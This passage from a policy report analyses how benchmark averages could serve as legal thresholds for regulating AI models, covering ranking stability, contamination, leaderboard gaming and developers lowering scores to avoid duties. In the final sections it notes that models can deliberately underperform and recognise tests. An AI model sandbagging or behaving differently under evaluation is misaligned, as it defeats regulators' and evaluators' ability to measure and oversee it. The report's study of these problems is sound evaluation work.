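In their own removal test, Hobbhahn and colleagues found "almost no perturbations in the rank order". They dropped one benchmark at a time and compared the new ranking of all 33 models with the original. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.913 to 0.932, which means that 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. With two benchmarks removed, 31 to 53 pairs did. Keeping only GPQA-diamond and MATH changed the ranking most. A threshold on the plain average of those two would cover twelve models, excluding Llama 2 7B, whose mathematics score is implausible, while one on the average of MMLU-Pro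 and HumanEval would cover six.

The two exercises agree more closely than they seem to. Dropping one test from the plain average reverses one or two of the 32 pairs that include GPT-4o, or 3 to 6 per cent, and the study's figures work out at 3 to 4 per cent of all pairs. GPT-4o's position is no more fragile than most. As with the noise test, a small share of reversed pairs can still have a large legal effect. If a regulator dropped the mathematics test, the legal duties would no longer apply to two of the nine covered models.

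### Why varied tests make a ranking less stable

The obvious remedy is a broader set of tests, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend making benchmarks as diverse as possible. But breadth has a drawback, which Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by treating a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are the voters, the models are the candidates, and the leaderboard is the result.

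Some leaderboards ignore the size of each score and count how often one model beats another, like a ballot in which voters only rank the candidates. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet three reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of votes: no single voter dictates the result, A finishes above B if every voter prefers A to B, and the order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

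Leaderboards based on win rates fail the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks. The models rank in the order A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. Across all tasks, A and B each have 10 head-to-head wins and C has 7. Suppose a fourth model, D, is added that loses to B on every task, beats A on three and beats C on seven. B now has 19 wins and A has 16 (the paper prints 17, which doesn't affect the order), so B moves ahead of A, although their relative order is the same as before on every task. If a legal threshold were based on win rates, a company could change a rival's status by releasing a mediocre model.

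A plain average avoids this problem because D's scores don't affect any other model's average. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the size of the scores. But using their size also makes the average sensitive to how widely each test spreads the models out, and Zhang and Hardt set out to measure this sensitivity. They imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. All models then move towards the same guessing score, so the gaps between them shrink but their order on that task stays the same. This changes the average in the same way as giving the task less weight. In the four-benchmark example, scrambling 30 per cent of the MATH answers would be enough to put Qwen2.5-72B below GPT-4o.

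Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of scrambled answers that would disturb each leaderboard's ranking most. They compared the effect with the leaderboard's diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. Scrambling could reverse the order of 12 per cent of the pairs of models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13. The figure was 54 per cent for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions and had a diversity of 0.82. Across seven leaderboards based on averages, plus three artificial or single-task ones for comparison, diversity and sensitivity to scrambling had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, across eleven leaderboards based on win rates, where the test was adding extra models instead of scrambling answers.

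If every test ranks the models in the same order, any weighted average of the tests gives that order too, and a regulator could get the same ranking from a single test. The more the tests disagree, the more the ranking depends on the weights.

These figures describe the worst case, in which the search could scramble nearly all of a task's answers. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, scrambling could reverse only 13 per cent of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many of that leaderboard's top 100 models came from developers who faced few entry requirements, and Zhang and Hardt suspect that unreliable entries added to the apparent disagreement. The trade-off is real, but a regulator can expect ordinary changes of weight to alter rankings much less than in the worst case.

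*Beyond Arrow* (2026) replies that sound aggregation is possible if the actual rankings obey certain natural restrictions, because Arrow's result requires a method that works for every possible pattern of rankings. A legal threshold also does not need a full ranking, only a comparison of each model with the reference. A regulator could ask whether a model matches the reference on at least half of the tests, and the release of other models could not affect the answer. In the four-benchmark data, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini each beat GPT-4o on two tests and lose on two, so the outcome would depend on how the rule treats a draw.

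#### Evidence from current models

*DashArena* (August 2026) illustrates the stable end of the trade-off. It ranks eight models on a single skill, building interactive data dashboards, using 120 tasks. Removing any one topic left Kendall's tau at 0.857 or higher, so at most two of the 28 pairs of models swapped order, and no model moved more than two places. The leading group was stable, but small samples of tasks could not separate the closely spaced models in the middle. A threshold meant to divide leaders from followers may well fall within that middle group.

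Even tests of the same broad skill can rank the best models differently, so the choice of test matters even after the skill has been chosen. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Coding made up 20 per cent of the index, split equally between Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode. Astra led on Terminal-Bench, by 59.1 per cent to 52.0, while Fable led on SciCode. Giving the whole coding share to Terminal-Bench would have put Astra at least 0.7 points ahead of Fable relative to their original scores, and giving it all to SciCode would have favoured Fable.

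A regulator could make the selection less arbitrary by starting from a large collection of tests and requiring any shortlist to represent it. *Metritocracy* (2025) borrows such a requirement from the theory of electing committees. If enough tests in the collection rank a model near the top, the shortlist has to reflect that. This would stop the regulator from dropping every test on which a particular model excels, but someone would still have to choose the collection.

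### How developers can exploit the mix

Developers have an interest in which tests are chosen when the choice affects whether their models cross the line. The easiest way for them to influence the comparison is to report only favourable results. Either company in the tie at 53 could truthfully advertise its model as the better coder by quoting one test and leaving out the other. VentureBeat describes MMLU-Pro, one of the tests in the Joint Research Centre study, as a benchmark that AI companies have long cited in their marketing.

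Under a legal threshold, a developer who wants to avoid the duties prefers low scores, which reverses the usual incentive. If the rule let developers average whichever results they had, Alibaba could keep Qwen2.5-72B below the threshold by not reporting its mathematics score. The rule could prevent this by requiring results from every test or by letting the regulator run the missing one.

Developers can also train their models for the tests that count. Even without using the test questions themselves, they can train on similar problems, which raises the score faster than it raises the ability the test is supposed to represent. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to target to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. For a plain average, the best strategy is to start with the tasks on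 which the model has most room to improve and continue until the total gain closes its gap with the leading model.

They applied this to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and to 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many tasks a typical model would need.

| Method of combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
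| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The plain mean is among the easiest ways of combining scores to manipulate, since a very large gain on a few tasks can make up for mediocre results on the rest. A win rate limits what a model can gain from any one task, because the model cannot do better than first place. Gordienko and colleagues assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score and does not lower scores on the others. Real manipulation would be harder, so their comparison of the methods is more useful than their exact counts.

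HELM, a set of evaluations that originally ranked models by win rate, used mean scores for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. For a legal threshold, that dependence is probably a worse fault than vulnerability to manipulation.

Reaching a threshold also takes much less improvement than reaching first place. Mistral Large is 1.4 points short of GPT-4o in total across the four tests, so a small improvement on any one of them would be enough to reach the threshold. Nova Pro is 11.6 points short and could close the gap by raising only its HumanEval score, from 81.7 to 93.3. A developer with a model in Qwen2.5-72B's position could instead stay below the threshold by putting a little less effort into mathematics, which outsiders could hardly distinguish from an ordinary business decision.

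The remaining method is to lobby over the list of tests itself. No rule described so far has fixed a set of tests to average, so companies have not fought over one. The nearest precedent is California's SB 1047, where industry groups attacked the benchmark definition as uncertain and the bill's author later removed it. In the four-benchmark example, Alibaba would want mathematics removed. Mistral would want to keep all four tests, because removing any of them except MATH would bring Mistral Large into scope. Each company could find respectable technical reasons for its position. For example, HumanEval may no longer separate the best models, which is a good reason to drop it regardless of who proposes doing so.

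Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that their indicators of whether a benchmark is generally accepted are "prone to cherry-picking", and would give the final say to the body that selects the tests. They also suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group could oversee the selection. The group would be more credible if it settled its criteria and weights before seeing how particular models scored. It could then publish how many models each rejected alternative would have covered, so that outsiders could see how its choice affected the number of models covered.

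### When tests wear out

Even a well-chosen basket of tests goes out of date quickly. Within a year of the study's publication, none of the four tests in the worked example was a good way to compare leading models. Artificial Analysis's revision history shows that the company dropped three of them, or close relatives of them. It removed MATH-500, a selection of problems from the MATH benchmark, in August 2025 and MMLU-Pro in January 2026. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA-diamond, calling it an exceptional test "that has now been saturated" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The fourth, HumanEval, was already under suspicion in the study itself.

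The study's formal definition of saturation might not have caught this. It requires each of the three best models to score within one percentage point of the ceiling, which on GPQA-diamond allows only one wrong answer. If the answer key contained two mistakes, a model that answered every question correctly would still fall short, and the test would never officially be saturated unless the regulator lowered the ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or wrongly labelled.

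They suggest using citations to judge whether a benchmark is generally accepted, but this makes it harder to replace old benchmarks. By their count in July 2025, HumanEval had 5,561 citations, GPQA 823 and MMLU-Pro 516, so the test most likely to be outdated was also the best established by this measure. A new benchmark hard enough for the latest models will usually have few citations.

How much saturation matters depends on where the threshold is. A test on which the leading models all score 97 per cent can't rank them, but it can still show whether a small new model has reached GPT-4o's level. A threshold fixed at that level could keep the same tests for years, as long as their questions remained sound. Saturation would still distort the results, but less. GPT-4o scored 90.2 on HumanEval, so a new model that scores 97 can trail it by up to 6.8 points in total on the other three tests and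 still be covered.

A threshold close to the best models' scores leaves no slack in the choice of tests. If every leading model scores about 97 on a test, the test adds about the same amount to each model's average and no longer affects their order. If two of four tests are saturated in this way, only the other two still distinguish the leading models. The regulator then has to add harder tests, and scores on them will not be directly comparable with the old ones.

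### What a revision does to existing models

Revisions to the Artificial Analysis index can move a model across a fixed threshold. According to The Decoder, the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 in August and at 51 the next month, under version 4.3. A legal threshold of 55 would have covered the model in August but not in September.

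The number of developers covered can change just as abruptly. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI, Meta and Z AI were all less than 10 points behind the leading model, which put six companies above 50. On version 4.3, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that reached 50.

Defining the threshold by a reference model corrects for the shift in scale, since the reference model's score falls too, but not for changes in the models' order. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. In June, the company upgraded three of the index's tests, removed a saturated test and gave more weight to tasks in which models act as agents. Artificial Analysis (2026) then put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44, Kimi K2.6 at 43 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 42. If Kimi K2.6 had been the reference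 model, the rule would have covered MiMo-V2.5-Pro but not DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and the reverse in June.

A newer version of the DeepSeek model doesn't explain the reversal. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a later comparison by Artificial Analysis, uses the April release and has DeepSeek ahead by 45 to 43. Gaps this small could still be partly luck, but it is harder to dismiss the change further up the table, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from three points behind GPT-5.5 to nine.

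Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. The public index changes more often than that. It revised its list of tests five times between January and October 2026, and none of the ten tests in the January version remains in its original form. Even so, a review every six months would be frequent for a law, because each one could change the status of models that companies have already released and customers already use.

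At each review, the regulator would have to decide whether to leave those models' status alone or retest them all. If it left their status alone, two equally capable models might be subject to different duties because one came out a month earlier. Retesting costs money and may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn a model. The rule should name the version of the basket behind each decision. Raschka does this even for a free gallery of model profiles, recording the date of the scores and checking the index version before updating them. If the regulator ran the old and new tests side by side for one period, it could also see which models changed status only because of the revision, and it could use the overlap to place both sets of tests on one scale with item response theory.

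#### Fixed and moving thresholds

New tests make it possible to keep measuring the best models, but they don't determine whether the threshold should rise as those models improve. Suppose a rule covers every model that scores at least 80 per cent as much as the best one, much like the yearly percentage that one critic of the Center for AI Policy suggested. Without OpenAI's three reasoning models, o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, the best plain average in the study is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 73.7, so the threshold is 59.0 and the rule covers ten models. Including the reasoning models raises the best average to 84.4 and the threshold to 67.5, so the rule no longer covers seven of those ten, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, even though their own scores haven't changed.

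This is the wrong result for a rule aimed at known dangers, because Llama 3.1 405B is as capable as before. A fixed threshold would keep all seven models subject to the rule.

Hobbhahn and colleagues nevertheless propose a moving threshold, to match the AI Act's moving definition. They would place it between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest one that does not, and they accept that some models would drop out of the category as the threshold rose. To set the threshold this way, the authority must already know which models belong to the most advanced group. The benchmark average only helps it extend that judgement consistently to new models.

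## Leaked test questions and deliberate shifting of scores

A benchmark score is meant to show how well a model answers questions that were not in its training data. Contamination occurs when that data includes test questions or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, which usually makes the score too high. A legal threshold would also give some developers a reason to want a score that is too low.

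### How test questions reach the training data

Developers train large models on more text than anyone could read, much of it from the web. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists three ways test questions get into training data: web pages quote them, public datasets include them, and developers generate synthetic training data from benchmark problems. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that DCLM-baseline, a widely used public collection of web text, contained 27.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU and 16.2 per cent of those in MMLU-Pro.

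The usual defence is to search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. The K2-Horizon team looked for matching runs of eight tokens, extended each match as far as it would go, and deleted documents that were close enough to a test question. They found little contamination but acknowledge that this search misses paraphrased or translated questions, which can be just as useful to a model as exact copies. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model, trained on reworded test questions, matched the scores of far larger ones.

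A developer with a small dataset can also look for reworded copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks by meaning as well as wording. Doing the same for trillions of words would be much harder. There is also no clear line between a reworded copy and a new question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that contamination can come from datasets derived from a benchmark, even if they don't repeat its wording.

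For the invented question about a braking car at the start of this report, a forum post that gives the question and its answer would be a plain leak, and so would a German translation. An exercise about a lorry that slows from 30 metres per second would be less clearly a leak, because it is closer to what any physics textbook contains.

### Practice on similar tasks

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that textbook-style practice is not malpractice. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained this way were better prepared, the organisers did not forbid it, and athletes came to regard it as good preparation. A model that has practised programming really is better at programming, and a rule against practice would have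 to define how similar an exercise may be to a test question.

Practice still distorts comparisons when some models have had more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained later, when developers' reports had begun to mention exercises resembling the tests. At the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic.

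The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance. They also removed the lettered options from MMLU and recorded which answer each model gave the highest probability. The newer models' lead again almost disappeared. These models had improved at answering multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily in their knowledge of the subjects tested.

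Hobbhahn and colleagues' composite would give models credit for skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which a regulator has little reason to care about. At equal compute, the newer models led by 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.4 on GPQA and 1.6 on MATH level 5. The same extra training reduced these leads to 2.4, 0.2 and 1.3 points. Practice therefore explains nearly all of the lead on GPQA but only part of the leads on the other two tests, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that exercises more like those tests would have reduced the leads further.

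### Fresh questions as a check

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

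The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers checked. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on it. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old test tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. They doubted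 that the leading models' developers had been more careful with their training data, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

Newer checks apply the same idea to agents and find larger drops, even in strong models. MaxxBench (2026) makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent on the changed tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0. These drops are harder to interpret than those on GSM1k, because a changed requirement can make a task harder even for a programmer who has never seen the original.

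### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that it had helped select in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

The company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In one, the automatic checks required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could not score above 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

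A model can pass a faulty task if it has memorized the original programmers' bug fix. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The model's written reasoning on one task included a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

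OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. Each model had therefore seen at least some of the material, but the questioning didn't measure how many points each had gained from it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same procedure found fewer and milder leaks.

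This happened four months after the Joint Research Centre released the study in which Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If those 50 are typical of the full set, about eight are faulty. A law that adopted the suggestion would have needed a new test before its first six-monthly review.

### Detecting a leak, and missing one

Writing a matching test is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to detect contamination from a model's behaviour alone. The strongest evidence is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave four base models some solved examples and one test question, then let them continue writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and in one case copied a spelling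 mistake, "examble".

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, 80.1 per cent of GSM8K and 34.6 per cent of the main GPQA set. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8 per cent of HumanEval, while the other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, reproduced less than 10 per cent. No model reproduced more than 0.4 per cent of MMLU-Pro, but its questions may still have been in the training data, since a sixth of them appear in DCLM-baseline and a model can't always recite the questions it was trained on.

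The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's fell from 80.0 to 75.0, and the other two models' averages fell by about 1.5 points or less. A threshold of 80 would have covered both ERNIE and MiMo before this adjustment and neither after it.

The adjusted scores are best read as the lowest scores that the evidence allows, rather than as estimates of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE's score on GSM8K drops from 91.2 to 17.2 when its leaked questions count as wrong. But those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9 per cent of questions that it did not reproduce, so it answered about 86 per cent of these correctly. If the model had never seen these questions, the leak added about five points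 to its score, rather than the full 74. The leak may have added more if the model had seen them but failed to recite them.

Another way to detect leaked test questions is to hide part of a question, such as an answer option, and ask the model to fill it in. A model that often guesses the missing text correctly has probably seen the questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on newly written questions than on public benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because answer options tend to follow patterns, so a correct guess on its own is weak evidence of a leak.

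Many methods for detecting leaked questions measure a model's confidence, assuming it will be more confident about text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had contaminated themselves. In favourable conditions, the best method could tell a leaked question from an unleaked one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For reasoning models, most methods performed close to chance. Contaminated models had also become more confident about similar questions they had never seen, which removed the difference that the detectors rely on.

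Comparing scores across versions of a test can also miss contamination. *CleanScore* describes an analysis of 74 small models that researchers had contaminated in known ways. The measure of inflation rose to 0.187 for models trained on the test itself and stayed near zero for models trained only on legitimate practice material. For models trained on a paraphrased test it was −0.091, so an auditor would have found no sign of inflation.

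A regulator can therefore treat some signs of leaked questions as proof, especially when a model recites a test question along with its answer, but finding no such signs is not evidence that the model was not trained on the test questions.

### What a leak does to the composite

Wang and colleagues also measured how much their leaks raised scores, comparing each model with the same model after similar training without test questions. Scores rose by an average of 8.8 points for one model and 7.4 for the other across six benchmarks, and by 9.2 and 3.6 points on GPQA alone. The table converts these and earlier figures into the composite of Hobbhahn and colleagues, where GPT-4o, the reference model, has a standard error of 0.13.

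| Source of the extra points | Change in benchmark scores | Shift in composite | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer training practices | +3.6 on MMLU-Pro, +1.4 on GPQA, +1.6 on MATH | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Leak of GPQA | +3.6 to +9.2 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| Mistral Large recalls all of HumanEval | 86.6 to 100 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| Similar leaks of all four tests | +7.4 to +8.8 on each | 0.75 to 0.90 | 5.8 to 6.9 |

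A leak of one small test can thus shift the average by as much as ordinary chance variation, or about twice as much, and a leak of all four would shift it by far more. The larger of the two rises on GPQA would put any of the three models just below GPT-4o (Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro) over the threshold. Leaks of all four tests would put at least six models over it. These estimates come from small models, and a stronger model would usually gain less because it already answers more of the questions correctly.

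Adding questions to a test doesn't help if the new ones leak too. Leaks raise scores, so averaging several tests doesn't cancel their effect. The effect cancels only if the reference model has gained equally from leaks. This is unlikely if the reference model is old, because copies of a public test accumulate on the web and newer models have had more chance to learn from them. Accidental leaks will therefore tend to bring harmless models under a rule rather than leave dangerous ones out.

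### Picking the best of many results

A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The votes determine each model's rating. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was preparing to launch Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a rival developer.

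Every rating includes some luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest rating among two equally good models will on average be 0.56s above their true level, among ten 1.54s, and among 27 about 2s. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

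LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer may test unreleased models and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of ratings in a simulation where testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives another figure of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes arrived.

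LMArena is right that the size of the effect depends on the spread, and its figure is more relevant to the site than the simulation is. It also replied, correctly, that the ratings of the identical models were within each other's margin of error. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who is allowed to withdraw the lower rating benefits from the chance difference until enough new votes come in. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

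A fixed benchmark collects no new votes that could correct a score. If GPT-4o's answers are as random as in the earlier simple example of repeated runs, its composite would vary by about 0.11 between runs. The best of ten runs would then be about 0.16 too high on average, enough to lift Mistral Large over the threshold. A rule can prevent this by requiring developers to name the model version and the number of runs in advance and to report the average of all runs. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every submitted result. They also warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use, so a legal test would have to be run on the released model.

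### When a low score pays

A developer whose model is close to a legal threshold could avoid the cost of safety evaluations, reports and security measures by making the model score slightly lower. Nobody has yet observed a developer doing this, but no law has yet imposed duties based on a benchmark average.

The European Code of Practice already gives signatories a smaller reward for low scores by exempting them from some external testing. A signatory itself runs both the new model and the reference model, and it would benefit if chance lowered the new model's score or raised the reference model's.

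Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipate two ways a developer could deliberately lower a model's composite score. The developer could make the model less capable, either in general or on the test that would reduce the composite most. It could also run a capable model in a way that fails to bring out its ability, which they call underelicitation. They offer three main answers, which work best in different cases.

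#### Loss of reputation

A low score on a well-known test makes a model look weak, so a developer that deliberately lowered its scores would lose customers. This should deter companies that compete for the top of the leaderboards. The deterrent is much weaker near the threshold, where a small reduction is enough to bring a model under it. Qwen2.5-72B would fall below GPT-4o if it lost about 1.2 points on each of the four tests, and few customers would notice or care about that drop.

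The deterrent also depends on customers looking at the same tests as the regulator. A company could score modestly on the regulator's older test and advertise excellent results on newer ones. The gap might make a regulator suspicious, but differences between the tests can also produce it.

#### A ban on training on the test

Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. They expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. Wang and colleagues found that most detectors barely worked on reasoning models, which makes it doubtful that statistical analysis would reveal them. The detectors also test whether a model has seen the questions. Many models have seen them by accident, so a positive result would not prove that the developer broke the rule. Whistleblowers can reveal intent, but only if somebody inside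 the company knows about it and is willing to speak.

A ban would also not cover decisions about practice, such as giving a model fewer mathematics exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same additional practice before testing it. This might work better here, because it could make up for practice that a developer had left out. They designed the method to make comparisons fair and did not try it on deliberately weakened models. A regulator would also have to train each developer's model further. Their experiments on 56 models, all much smaller than today's leading ones, took about 10,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

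#### Retesting by the authority

The strongest of the three answers is to let the authority repeat the test. If the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the authority's result counts. This would catch false reports, broken test settings and selective use of bad runs. For example, under the earlier assumption about randomness, the worst of five honest runs would on average put Qwen2.5-72B just below the threshold, but a new run would probably put it back above.

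The authority needs a rule for what counts as substantially better. Even without manipulation, two runs of the same model would typically differ by about 0.15 on the composite, which is more than Qwen2.5-72B's lead over GPT-4o. If the authority always used the higher of two results, it would slightly overstate every model's score. Averaging its own runs would avoid this.

Retesting is less useful for agents, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise, because agents also need tools and instructions, which give the tester more ways to set up the test badly. An authority that copies the developer's methods also copies their weaknesses, so it would need to be free to try better methods and to test the reference model with them too. Repeating a test exactly also doesn't help if the problem is in the model. Models can underperform selectively and sometimes recognise tests, which the *UK AISI Alignment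 Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes as a threat to the validity of evaluations.

#### Contamination as an excuse

Contamination gives developers another way to argue for a lower score. A company whose model is just above the threshold could truthfully say that some questions had leaked and ask the regulator to discount them. If the regulator counted every leaked question as wrong, as in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a very capable model could escape the rule because its developer had been careless with the training data. ERNIE's score of 17.2 on GSM8K would suggest that the model can hardly do school arithmetic, which is almost certainly false. Because the rule is meant to catch capable models, a fairer response is to retest the model on new questions and leave its status unchanged until the results are in.

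### Open and hidden questions

New questions are useful only while they stay secret, and secrecy causes problems when a law relies on the test. If the questions are public, a developer can test its own model, predict whether the rule will cover it and challenge a mistaken result, and outside researchers can repeat the test. But the questions will also spread across the web, and developers can prepare their models to score higher or lower on them. Keeping the questions secret makes leaks less likely, but the companies bound by the result have to trust whoever holds the test.

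That trust could be misplaced even if the holder is honest. Reviewers examined every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet OpenAI's engineers later found 82 faulty ones. They could find them because they had access to the tasks and the automatic checks. A hidden test with as many faults could determine companies' legal duties for years without outsiders being able to show what was wrong.

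Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the authority keep a hidden set of questions alongside the public tests. Comparing a model's scores on the two could reveal manipulation in both directions. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them, while a much higher score on the hidden questions may mean that the model was made to underperform on the public ones.

However, a regulator would need about 460 public questions and as many hidden ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point difference between the two scores, assuming one answer per question and scores near 50 per cent. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions. Developers could keep making smaller shifts, such as the one or two points that matter near a threshold, almost indefinitely without being detected.

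According to *FictionalQA* (2025), existing ways to limit leaks include constantly updating a benchmark's questions and keeping them on a private server that runs the test. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues kept the problems private but published the code for running the test. They promised to release the problems by June 2025 or once three independently developed open models scored 95 per cent, whichever came first. To test commercial models, they still had to send the problems to the developers' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked that way.

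A regulator could adapt this by using each set of hidden questions for a limited period and then publishing it. Developers could not check a result when it took effect, but they could check it after the questions were published and appeal if they found faults. Until then, they could use a public set of similar questions to estimate their results. The reference model would also have to be tested on each new set, since no two sets are equally hard.

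The main obstacle is the work of replacing the questions. GSM1k required writing 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones, and those tested only school arithmetic. Hard science questions need expert authors and reviewers, and the realistic tasks used to test agents take even longer to create. Secrecy would also not correct for differences in how much models have practiced for a test. Access to GPQA's questions was restricted to prevent leaks, yet nearly all of newer models' lead on GPQA came from practice.

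## Whether a high average shows a dangerous capability

Even if a benchmark average is precise, free of leaked questions and based on a sensible mix of tests, a rule that imposes safety duties on high-scoring models still assumes that the average measures general ability. It also assumes that general ability indicates a specific danger, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or automate AI research. The common factor behind benchmark scores supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second.

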